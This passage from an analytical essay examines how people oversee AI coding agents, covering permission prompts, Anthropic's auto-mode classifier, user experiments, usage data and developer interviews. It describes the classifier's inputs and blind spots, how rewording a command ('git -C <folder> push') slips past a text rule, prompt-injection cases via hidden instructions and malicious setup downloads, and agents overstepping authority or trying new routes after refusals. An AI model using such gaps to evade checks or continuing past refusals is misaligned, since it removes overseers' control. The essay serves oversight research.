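These results show that automation changes the experience of control, but they don't measure how much control someone has. A person's actual control depends on what would have happened if she had given a different command. If a robot always picks up the bowl, a user who asks for the bowl may feel that she caused it to do so. She would discover that she had no influence only by asking for something else, such as a cup. Someone judging the time between one command and its result has no information about what other commands would have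 done.

People can also underestimate how much control they have. A developer who lets an agent run overnight on a copy of her project may feel that she has little to do with the work, but she keeps a great deal of control over the project because she can read the changes in the morning and discard them all.

The feeling of control also affects what operators do. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching the process to manual. She linked this to the importance of skill to workers. Their job was boring and carried heavy responsibility, but gave them no chance to maintain the skills it required. An operator who doesn't feel that a result is hers might also check it less carefully, although Berberian and colleagues' experiment did not test this.

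### From control rooms to AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply these findings to agents built on language models. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that Bainbridge's irony holds for AI agents too, and that supervising them erodes the abilities needed to do it, including skills that users stop practising. The paper draws on earlier research and includes no new experiment.

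The supervisor of an AI agent has a harder job in some ways than the operator of a plant. She is usually the agent's user as well, so she is trying to finish her own work while she checks the agent's. She would have to review the agent's plans, written reasoning, tool use and file changes, which appear faster than she can read them. The written reasoning may not even show what led to the agent's actions. Developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests.

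Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses and displays that help users catch up with what an agent has done. They also want organisations to rotate supervisors and preserve their skills. These proposals resemble Bainbridge's suggestion that operators take manual control for part of each shift, and they have the same drawback, since people would have to do some work that the machine could do.

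An AI agent may also change while someone is learning to supervise it. Richard, Frase and colleagues point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) that an agent with a memory can behave differently from one week to the next without any announced update. A plant operator could spend years learning how a plant behaves in normal operation, but an agent's user may learn when to trust it and then find that her experience no longer applies.

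Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 practices for testing military systems and identified eight underlying assumptions that AI agents weaken. Some concern whether a person can supervise the system. The review did not assess methods for testing this, partly because such tests require experiments on people, which were outside its scope. The tests also require a stable record of the agent's performance, because without one nobody can tell whether an operator trusts the agent too much or too little. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, a programme in which AI agents will search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight.

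## Experiments on approving an agent's actions

The operators in those experiments had to notice for themselves that something was wrong. A permission prompt should make this easier by drawing attention to one action. Researchers have tested whether people refuse dangerous actions when prompted, and whether they do better when they review a whole plan.

### From permission prompts to auto mode

Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in manual mode, its coding agent Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The user can approve or refuse the action, and can also tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind. The prompt protects users only if they can tell from its text what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that approving "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, lets the agent run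 whatever code the script contains.

In auto mode, actions are instead reviewed by a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks an action before it runs. The software first applies any fixed rules the user has set, which can allow a kind of action, forbid it or require a prompt. With a few exceptions, it then lets through edits to files in the project folder and actions that only read files. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, mostly shell commands and network requests.

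According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might mislead it, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain an attacker's instructions. A quick first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reconsiders the actions the first one flagged. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the second check cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%.

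By default the classifier blocks actions such as changing a live production system, deleting cloud storage in bulk or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The user can clear most of these blocks by naming the exact action. Asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises it to overwrite the project's shared history, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. The classifier also enforces limits stated in conversation, such as an order not to deploy until the user has reviewed the work. It rereads these limits from the conversation each time, so compacting the conversation can remove them. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must be guaranteed.

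When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. But when an agent continues after a refusal, its user may not know whether it still respects the boundary. This happened to one person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who had refused several requests and then watched the agent try another approach.

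Auto mode has a built-in rule that blocks data exfiltration, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service, even if the user approves it. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Organisations can block other actions in the same way. Individual users can also replace the built-in rule in their settings, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, so it only protects them from hasty approvals.

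In the blog migration, the classifier should have blocked the deletion of the old database, because the developer had struck that step from the plan. It would not have stopped the agent from editing the login code, because auto mode allows edits to files in the project folder without review. To prevent that, she would have needed a fixed rule forbidding changes to the login files.

### One dangerous command among many safe ones

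In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans, and later on the others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the change with an experiment on 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

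The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had refused.

These totals imply that the testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands and both missed 110. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone.

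The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

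A reviewer who catches 14% of bad actions is close to the lenient reviewer in the off-switch example, whose review was only just worth having. Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the testers refused, so it isn't clear whether their review was worth having.

### How much the experiment proves

The most serious doubt is about the testers' motivation. They weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt.

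Anthropic also has some evidence from real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, an AI model graded the sessions, and users had chosen the mode themselves. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so the manual sessions may have included more dangerous work.

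The testers' result is more worrying because the command was clearly dangerous, and subtler dangers should be harder to spot. Using such an obvious command may also make the classifier look better than it is. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action by hand. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse figure second-hand, from an outside stress test in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

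Anthropic also designed the experiment, built the classifier and sells the product. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and small design choices can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points. But the company decided which commands counted as clearly dangerous, and its classifier may be best at detecting those.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts the argument for the change. He thinks a classifier is better than constant approval because people who have to click "OK" every few steps will stop reading. But he points out that the classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

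Willison worries less about accidents than about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. Anthropic had hired another company, Trajectory Labs, to test for this, and none of its 720 attempted attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation. He imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download a helper program before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary setup, but the helper steals the user's data, and he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop it.

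The Trajectory Labs test also gives little evidence of what the classifier adds. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models when they ran without permission checks, so the models themselves accounted for nearly all of the resistance. Willison prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm. When Anthropic first released auto mode as a preview, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* similarly recommended using the mode in isolated environments.

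### Prompts that people read more carefully

People can do much better than 13.6%. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one example, the user told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the user did approve the auditor as a recipient.

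Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, with the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
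| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last kind of prompt told the reviewer that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from arranging that information around the consequence could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each version.

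Better prompts also take longer to read. Fifty decisions at 33 seconds each would take 28 minutes, about twice as long as with the short description. The software that tracks where each file came from can also block actions by itself. Hossain and colleagues found that this cut the share of unsafe actions one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026), found no clear advantage for automated review. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. A second relied on an automated reviewer. The third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data,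 choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

The standing rules gave the least protection. The share of excessive actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than with case-by-case approval and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still asked to make most decisions. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because people sometimes welcome an action they didn't ask for.

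The figures imply that people who approved each action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, and the automated reviewer about 54%. That reviewer was only modelled on commercial products, so its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of 89% for its own classifier. Across the studies, people caught about 60% of bad actions when 7 in 18 were excessive, 45% when half were unsafe and the prompt gave only a short description, and 13.6% when a whole session contained one dangerous command. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but people have more reason to read a request when they have just refused a bad one than when they have seen 50 harmless ones. Everyday coding is probably closer to Anthropic's experiment in how rarely bad requests appear.

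### Reviewing a plan before it runs

Anthropic's experiment is therefore good evidence against relying on frequent approval of small actions. It did not test how well people review goals and plans, because Anthropic never hid a dangerous step in a plan. Claude Code has a separate plan mode, in which the agent studies the project and proposes changes, and the user can edit the plan, approve it or ask for another. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, though a user may reject a plan simply because she prefers a different design.

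The best evidence on whether people find the flaws comes from an older experiment with a much weaker agent. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six everyday tasks in a simulation. The assistant wrote a numbered plan and then turned each step into an action. Half of the participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Separately, half could check each action as it came up and approve it, comment on it or replace it with their own. Combining these conditions gave four groups of about 60 people. The table shows how often tasks ended correctly in each group.

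| Task | Problem | No involvement | Checking actions | Editing the plan | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two currency trades | Plan put both trades in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repaying a credit card | Imperfect plan | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | Imperfect plan | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | None; the plan was correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
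| Booking flights | None; the plan was correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct plan, but the agent often chose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The averages don't differ reliably, because involvement helped with some tasks and hurt with others. In the currency task, the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed a trade unless someone split the step in two. People who could edit the plan were able to fix this, but few did. Checking the actions couldn't help, because the missing trade never came up for approval. In the trip task, the plan was fine, and checking let people catch the wrong itinerary as the agent chose it. In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and people who edited it made it worse.

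So each kind of review could catch only some mistakes, and most people missed even those. More than three quarters of those who checked the actions in the Japan task still ended up with a wrong result. Participants also trusted most of what they read. One wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Among those who could not edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each of the three flawed plans. In the credit card task, the flawed plan usually worked anyway, so trusting it did less harm than might be expected.

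Even when the final plan was of the highest quality, execution still went wrong in 235 of 717 cases. Current agents are far more capable than GPT-3.5-turbo, so they should make fewer such errors. They should also write better plans, in which case a person's edits would be less likely to improve a plan and more likely to make it worse. But the participants' main difficulty was that flawed plans looked right, and current agents' plans are probably even more convincing.

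Participants who edited plans and checked actions also reported a heavier mental load and were less confident in the parts they had worked on. He and colleagues did not find that this lower confidence made participants better at telling good plans from bad ones.

### What the operator keeps when a classifier holds the veto

Permission prompts give an operator formal authority over each command, but Anthropic's testers had little real authority because they approved 86% of the commands they should have refused. An operator who reviews as they did loses very little protection by letting a classifier decide instead, while a careful operator loses more.

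The operator also has fewer occasions to look at the work. In auto mode, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Auto mode encourages the agent to continue without stopping for clarifying questions, although the agent still asks them if the user's instructions call for it. A permission prompt is a poor way to learn what an agent is doing, but it brings the operator back to the screen, where she might notice something else.

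The classifier can't make up for this, because it looks for actions that are dangerous or unauthorised, not for results the operator would dislike. The script that left out the old comments was an ordinary file in the project folder, so the classifier wouldn't have reviewed it when the agent wrote it. The command to run the script wouldn't have mentioned comments.

The operator still sets the goal, approves the plan if she asks for one, and can stop the agent or return to manual mode at any time. She can also keep a veto over particular actions by setting a rule that forces a prompt even in auto mode. For example, a developer could require a prompt whenever the agent is about to send code to the shared repository. She would see few prompts, all about actions she had already decided were important, so she might well read them more carefully than Anthropic's testers read theirs. But such a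 rule checks only the text of a command, so it can miss the same action written another way. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses "git -C <folder> push".

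## Usage records and interviews from deployed agents

Anthropic's paid testers had no stake in the projects they worked on. Records of ordinary use cover people doing their own work, with their own files at risk, and include far more sessions than any experiment. But these records rarely show whether a user was right to approve an action or leave an agent alone. Interviews can help explain those choices, although they involve few people.

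### What Anthropic counted

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) uses two sets of records. One consists of interactive Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, the service through which other companies build Claude into their products. A tool call is one action by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. The researchers could see the context of each call but couldn't link calls into sessions.

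To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the conversations rather than read them themselves. Claude classified them by, for example, how complex the task was and whether a person was involved. The researchers checked the classifications against internal data where they could.

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell somewhat.

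The study's main finding is that more experienced Claude Code users chose full auto-approval more often but also interrupted more. People with fewer than 50 sessions chose full auto-approval, which means approving nothing by hand, in about 20% of sessions. Among people with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. (Full auto-approval is not the same as auto mode, which adds a classifier.) People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

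### A change of strategy, or less oversight?

Anthropic interprets these two increases as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work until something goes wrong, then step in, perhaps with a better sense of when to do so. If they had stopped paying attention, they would probably interrupt less. The company concludes that requiring people to approve every action would slow work down without necessarily making it safer.

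This interpretation is reasonable, and the testers' poor record with permission prompts makes it more plausible. But several less reassuring explanations would produce the same figures.

A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one when prompted, while a user on auto-approval can object only by interrupting. The study doesn't report refusals alongside interruptions, so experienced users may object no more often than beginners. Experienced users' turns may also contain more actions. If they contain twice as many, interrupting 9% of those turns is a slightly lower rate per action than interrupting 5% of beginners' turns.

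The interruptions may not come from the auto-approved sessions. If experienced users interrupted 15% of turns in the 60% of sessions where they still approve some actions, and never interrupted in the other 40%, the average would be 9%, as long as both kinds of session have similar numbers of turns. Anthropic could test this by counting interruptions in auto-approved sessions alone.

Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user already had enough help, in 7% the user wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% the requirements had changed. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of turns.

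Experienced users are also unusual. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that such people may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Between August and December 2025, the company's own staff went from 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The researchers treat this drop as a good sign, though they also treat more interruptions by the public as a good sign. Both readings could be right only if the meaning of an intervention count depends on how many mistakes there were to catch, and neither set of records includes that number. The study is fair evidence that experienced users still supervise their agents, but weak evidence about how many mistakes they notice.

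### When the agent asks first

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of cases), followed by stops to gather test results or other diagnostic information (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), ask for passwords or access (12%) and get approval for an action (11%).

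Asking an operator to choose between approaches can give her more influence than a permission prompt, because the work can still change direction at that point. However, the agent will ask only if it recognises that there is a choice to make. In the blog migration, the agent treated the comments from closed accounts as a technical detail and carried on. Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Auto mode also discourages questions about which approach to take.

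### People are less involved in complex tasks

In the API records, which include agents that other companies built, people were less involved in complex tasks, where the agent has more to decide. Tool calls showed some form of human involvement 87% of the time for simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of the time for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come mainly from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

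Of all the tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. These figures are probably too high. Claude sometimes inferred human involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was moderating a message that a person had written. But some customers may have people review the work later, which the records would not show.

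Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the risk adds up over a long job. At that rate, an agent that made 200 tool calls would take 1.6 irreversible actions on average, although these are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work. The rate also depends on what agents currently do. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can test and compare results before releasing them. Mistakes may be harder to catch or undo as agents take on more work in finance or customer service.

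### Prompts, plans and standing permissions

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users rejected 3% of permission prompts but 39% of plans. It takes the 97% approval rate for prompts as a sign that many people approve them without reading them.

The approval rate alone can't show that people approve carelessly. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands. The evidence of careless approval comes from the experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. The August figures do show that people use the two kinds of decision differently. A choice that goes one way 97% of the time conveys about 0.19 bits of information on average, while one that splits 61 to 39 conveys about 0.96, so an agent learns roughly five times as much about the user's wishes from a decision on a plan. This is a point in favour of high-level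 command, provided that people are rejecting the right plans.

Many users had also stopped requiring Claude to ask permission for whole classes of action. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let Claude run some shell commands without asking. Anthropic puts the share who allowed every shell command at 5%. Another 43% had allowed any command that starts a program such as Python, which is nearly as broad, because an agent can do almost anything by writing a Python script. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

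These people weren't reviewing actions carefully even without auto mode. Auto mode ignores the broadest standing permissions, so the classifier checks actions that would otherwise have run unchecked. Careful operators have more to lose by using it, but the records suggest that they are not typical.

### Why the flagged sessions don't show that auto mode is safer

The August figures also include the comparison of flagged sessions, in which serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. Anthropic took the sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. An AI model graded each session, giving one score from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and another for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant a severity of 7 or more, comparable to deleting rows from a live database.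 The rate of unrequested harm was higher in manual sessions at every level of severity.

Users chose the mode, so the gap doesn't show that switching modes would reduce harm. Two people in Anthropic's own accounts of satisfied customers choose the mode according to the work. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for routine work but checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode, and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. He goes back to manual approval when Claude reviews other people's code on his behalf. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval prevents as much harm as auto mode does.

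Flagging can also create a difference between the modes. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, 63 of which involve serious unrequested harm, so the modes are equally dangerous. If the safety system flags 1,000 manual sessions, including all 63 harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3%. It might flag 2,625 sessions in auto mode, again including all 63 harmful ones, perhaps because auto-mode sessions run longer and contain more that looks suspicious. The harmful share would then be 2.4%.

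Anthropic also doesn't explain how it graded actions that the user never asked for but approved at a prompt. A randomized trial would settle the causal question. Without one, the company could compare users whose default changed in August with similar users whose default changed later, which would reduce the influence of users' own choices on the result.

Zhou and Kunsman show how an operator can use her attention well, by approving the few actions where a mistake would be serious and delegating the rest. Engineers at Nuro also block the most dangerous commands. But the company that published these accounts chose which customers to feature, and people who delegate carelessly are less likely to appear in them.

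In an update dated 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. It noted that the August data cover only Claude Code. That limit matters because software is unusually easy to check. In its February study, Anthropic pointed out that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort.

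All these figures come from the company that sells the product, and outsiders can't easily verify them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with three outside groups: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Such partnerships could eventually provide an independent check.

### What developers do before and during the work

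Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most used coding agents every day, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers described setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing its output.

The developers did much of their work before the agent started. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete. Another wrote the central part of the code when the agent couldn't understand the plan. Several divided the work into small pieces, which left fewer decisions to the agent and made each result easier to test. They found it hard to judge how detailed their instructions should be. One kept telling the agent to use Python even when that seemed obvious, while others had left gaps in their instructions that agents filled badly.

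Hardly any developers watched their agents closely. Most never looked for the agent's reasoning, and those who read it only skimmed it. This fits poorly with the idea that experienced users actively monitor their agents. Some developers noticed trouble only because an agent had been running for an unusually long time or a conversation had taken too many turns. This matches Anthropic's finding that slowness, which a person can notice without knowing what the agent is doing, is a common reason for interrupting.

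Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect their participants didn't need to watch the agents because the tasks they gave them were small. Habits may also have changed since 2025. In Park and colleagues' more recent study, some developers followed the agent's reasoning and file changes, though often only briefly at a time. "I read for a bit, then go do something else," one said.

One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study found that correcting an agent that had strayed from its task didn't work, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. The robots that carried on with an old task after a new instruction had a similar fault. An operator who has to restart still controls the final result but loses the work already done.

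### The work that delegation creates

Developers also had a lot to do after the agent finished. One interviewee read every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes meant only for demonstrations. Reviewing was slow because the developers hadn't written the code. One who wanted to make a very small change, such as adjusting the text size, spent a long time working out how the program handled it. After each correction, developers felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

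Park and colleagues found that, throughout the process, developers had to keep the agent to what they intended, improve code that worked but was repetitive or hard to maintain, and understand a project they were no longer writing themselves. A good plan helped keep the agent to their intent, but they still had to review its work. One participant said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent", and that the agent's guesses became visible only in the finished work. The loss of comments in the blog migration resulted from such a guess.

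The framework changes Sheridan's learning stage the most. Developers write lessons into a file that the agent reads before future tasks, whereas Sheridan's supervisor would remember them. Park and colleagues call this stage updating assets. It accounted for 230 of the 1,114 excerpts they marked in online discussions, more than planning did. One developer kept a file of every mistake the agent had made. Others preferred hooks, which are small programs that run automatically at set points, because an agent may ignore a written instruction once its context fills up. Both methods let operators reuse a command without repeating it, but operators have to keep the files and hooks up to date.

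Many developers also gave part of the supervision to other agents. Some had one company's model review code written by another's, expecting the two to miss different problems. One built a system that passed messages between two agents and, if anything odd happened, froze the exchange and alerted the developer. This saves time, but the operator then relies on agents to learn about the work too, and has little chance of noticing a problem that the reviewing agent misses.

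Neither study measured whether these practices lead to better software, so they are better evidence of what the work involves than of how well people do it. Park and colleagues also explained Sheridan's framework to the developers before asking them to draw their own diagrams, which may have influenced what they drew. Huang and colleagues, whom Dhanorkar and colleagues cite, support the general picture. Their field observations and survey found that experienced developers rarely relied on an agent's first attempt.

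### Shortcuts in review

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that developers used when there was too much to review.

| Shortcut | Example | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treating the plan as a record of what the agent did | Reading the plan and ignoring the steps in between | The agent may depart from the plan or fill in details badly |
| Treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct | Reading test results in place of the code | The tests may not cover the mistake |
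| Skimming | Glancing at a summary and the names of the functions | A serious error can look ordinary |
| Trusting the agent on unfamiliar ground | Releasing a feature in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier | The reviewer may not recognise a mistake |

The first shortcut is the most relevant to high-level command, because developers who take it treat an instruction as evidence that the agent followed it. Five of the 17 developers relied on plans in this way. In He and colleagues' experiment with an older agent, execution went wrong in about a third of cases even when the plan was of the highest quality. The plan for the blog migration included a script to copy posts and comments, so a developer who treated the plan as a record of what the agent did would have believed that all the comments had been copied.

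The researchers regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because agents produce more than people can fully inspect. One participant argued that developers could stop reading code altogether if people took full responsibility for the tests. This would be a coherent form of control by command, in which the operator uses tests to specify what she wants and check whether she got it. But she would have to think of everything she cared about in advance. The developer with the blog, for example, would have needed a test that counted the comments before and after.

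Another participant gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when their reports agreed. Such agreement is weaker evidence when the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

### Does using agents erode the skill to supervise them?

These shortcuts might only show that people are busy, but Mitchell and colleagues make the more serious claim that supervising agents erodes the ability to supervise them. In the strongest version of their argument, Bainbridge's point about unused skills applies to everything a supervisor needs, including knowledge of the work, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing and a readiness to doubt it. Better agents also make fewer mistakes, and those are harder to recognise, so the supervisor meets the most difficult cases when she is least prepared. She may not notice that her ability has declined, because most of what she approves turns out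 fine.

To support the claim that skills fade, the paper cites an observational study from several medical centres that examined whether endoscopists lost skill after exposure to AI in colonoscopy. The study is relevant because the doctors were doing real work, but an observational study can't exclude other causes. The paper also cites initial evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model had weaker brain connectivity. This evidence is much less persuasive because brain activity during one task doesn't measure what a person can do later, and writing an essay is a different task from checking one.

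As evidence that supervision gets worse, Mitchell and colleagues point to people who mistook fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy, and to the shortcuts that Dhanorkar and colleagues found. These studies show that people check badly, but not that they used to check better. A developer who skims may still be able to read code carefully. Anthropic's testers also did worse late in a session, but that looks like fatigue, which rest could cure. The developer who struggled to change the size of the text lacked knowledge of one project and could regain it by studying the code, whereas a loss of general programming skill would take much longer to repair.

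The argument therefore lacks a study that follows the same developers through months of using agents and regularly tests how well they find mistakes. Practice might also improve some abilities. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees described knowing what an agent tends to get wrong, and Anthropic suggests that experienced users are better at judging when to interrupt. People could become better at supervising agents while becoming worse at programming. That might work well for familiar mistakes, but it would be dangerous for an unfamiliar one that only a good programmer would spot.

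Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Companies train models partly on human feedback and often judge agents by how often users approve their work. Tired users approve confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so training could produce more of both, making careful review even less likely. The paper cites research in which people preferred models that flattered them, and gave favourable ratings to conversations that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. These findings make the loop plausible, but nobody has yet shown that it happens in coding agents, and the paper calls it only a potential problem.

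### Objections and remedies

The paper answers three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is under way. They add that agents are changing too fast for research on human thinking to keep up. The second reply is stronger, because people can learn when to trust a tool only if its behaviour stays fairly stable.

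Other critics might say that better displays and explanations would solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but argues that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom read them closely, and that no display prevents fatigue in a long session. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports both sides, since better prompts helped a great deal but people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

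The third objection is that supervision will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that no one has demonstrated such systems, and that an agent flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will sometimes fail some of them. Training on users' preferences won't make systems reliable if users prefer confident answers to accurate ones. A more modest version is harder to dismiss. If a classifier already stops more dangerous commands than people do, it may matter less that people are losing the ability to stop them. People would still need to judge whether the work was any good, since the classifier doesn't do that.

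The paper's many remedies include asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's, and having them regularly do the work without AI. Some developers already do the latter. One in Park and colleagues' sample periodically rewrote a risky piece of code by hand, "just to keep the map in my head". However, Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

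Another remedy, which would also test the argument, is for an organisation to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer finds them, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of threats. A reviewer who misses several could take a break, change tasks or retrain. After a year of this, the organisation would also know whether its reviewers were losing skill or were only tired on certain days. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a score intended to help reviewers could end up in their performance evaluations.

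## Accident and incident reports

Accident investigators study cases where control failed badly, whereas usage records mostly cover ordinary work, where a missed mistake might waste an hour of a developer's time. Investigators start from the outcome and use data recorders, messages and interviews to reconstruct what each person and machine did, sometimes second by second. These reconstructions can show how control fails, including in ways no researcher would have thought to test.

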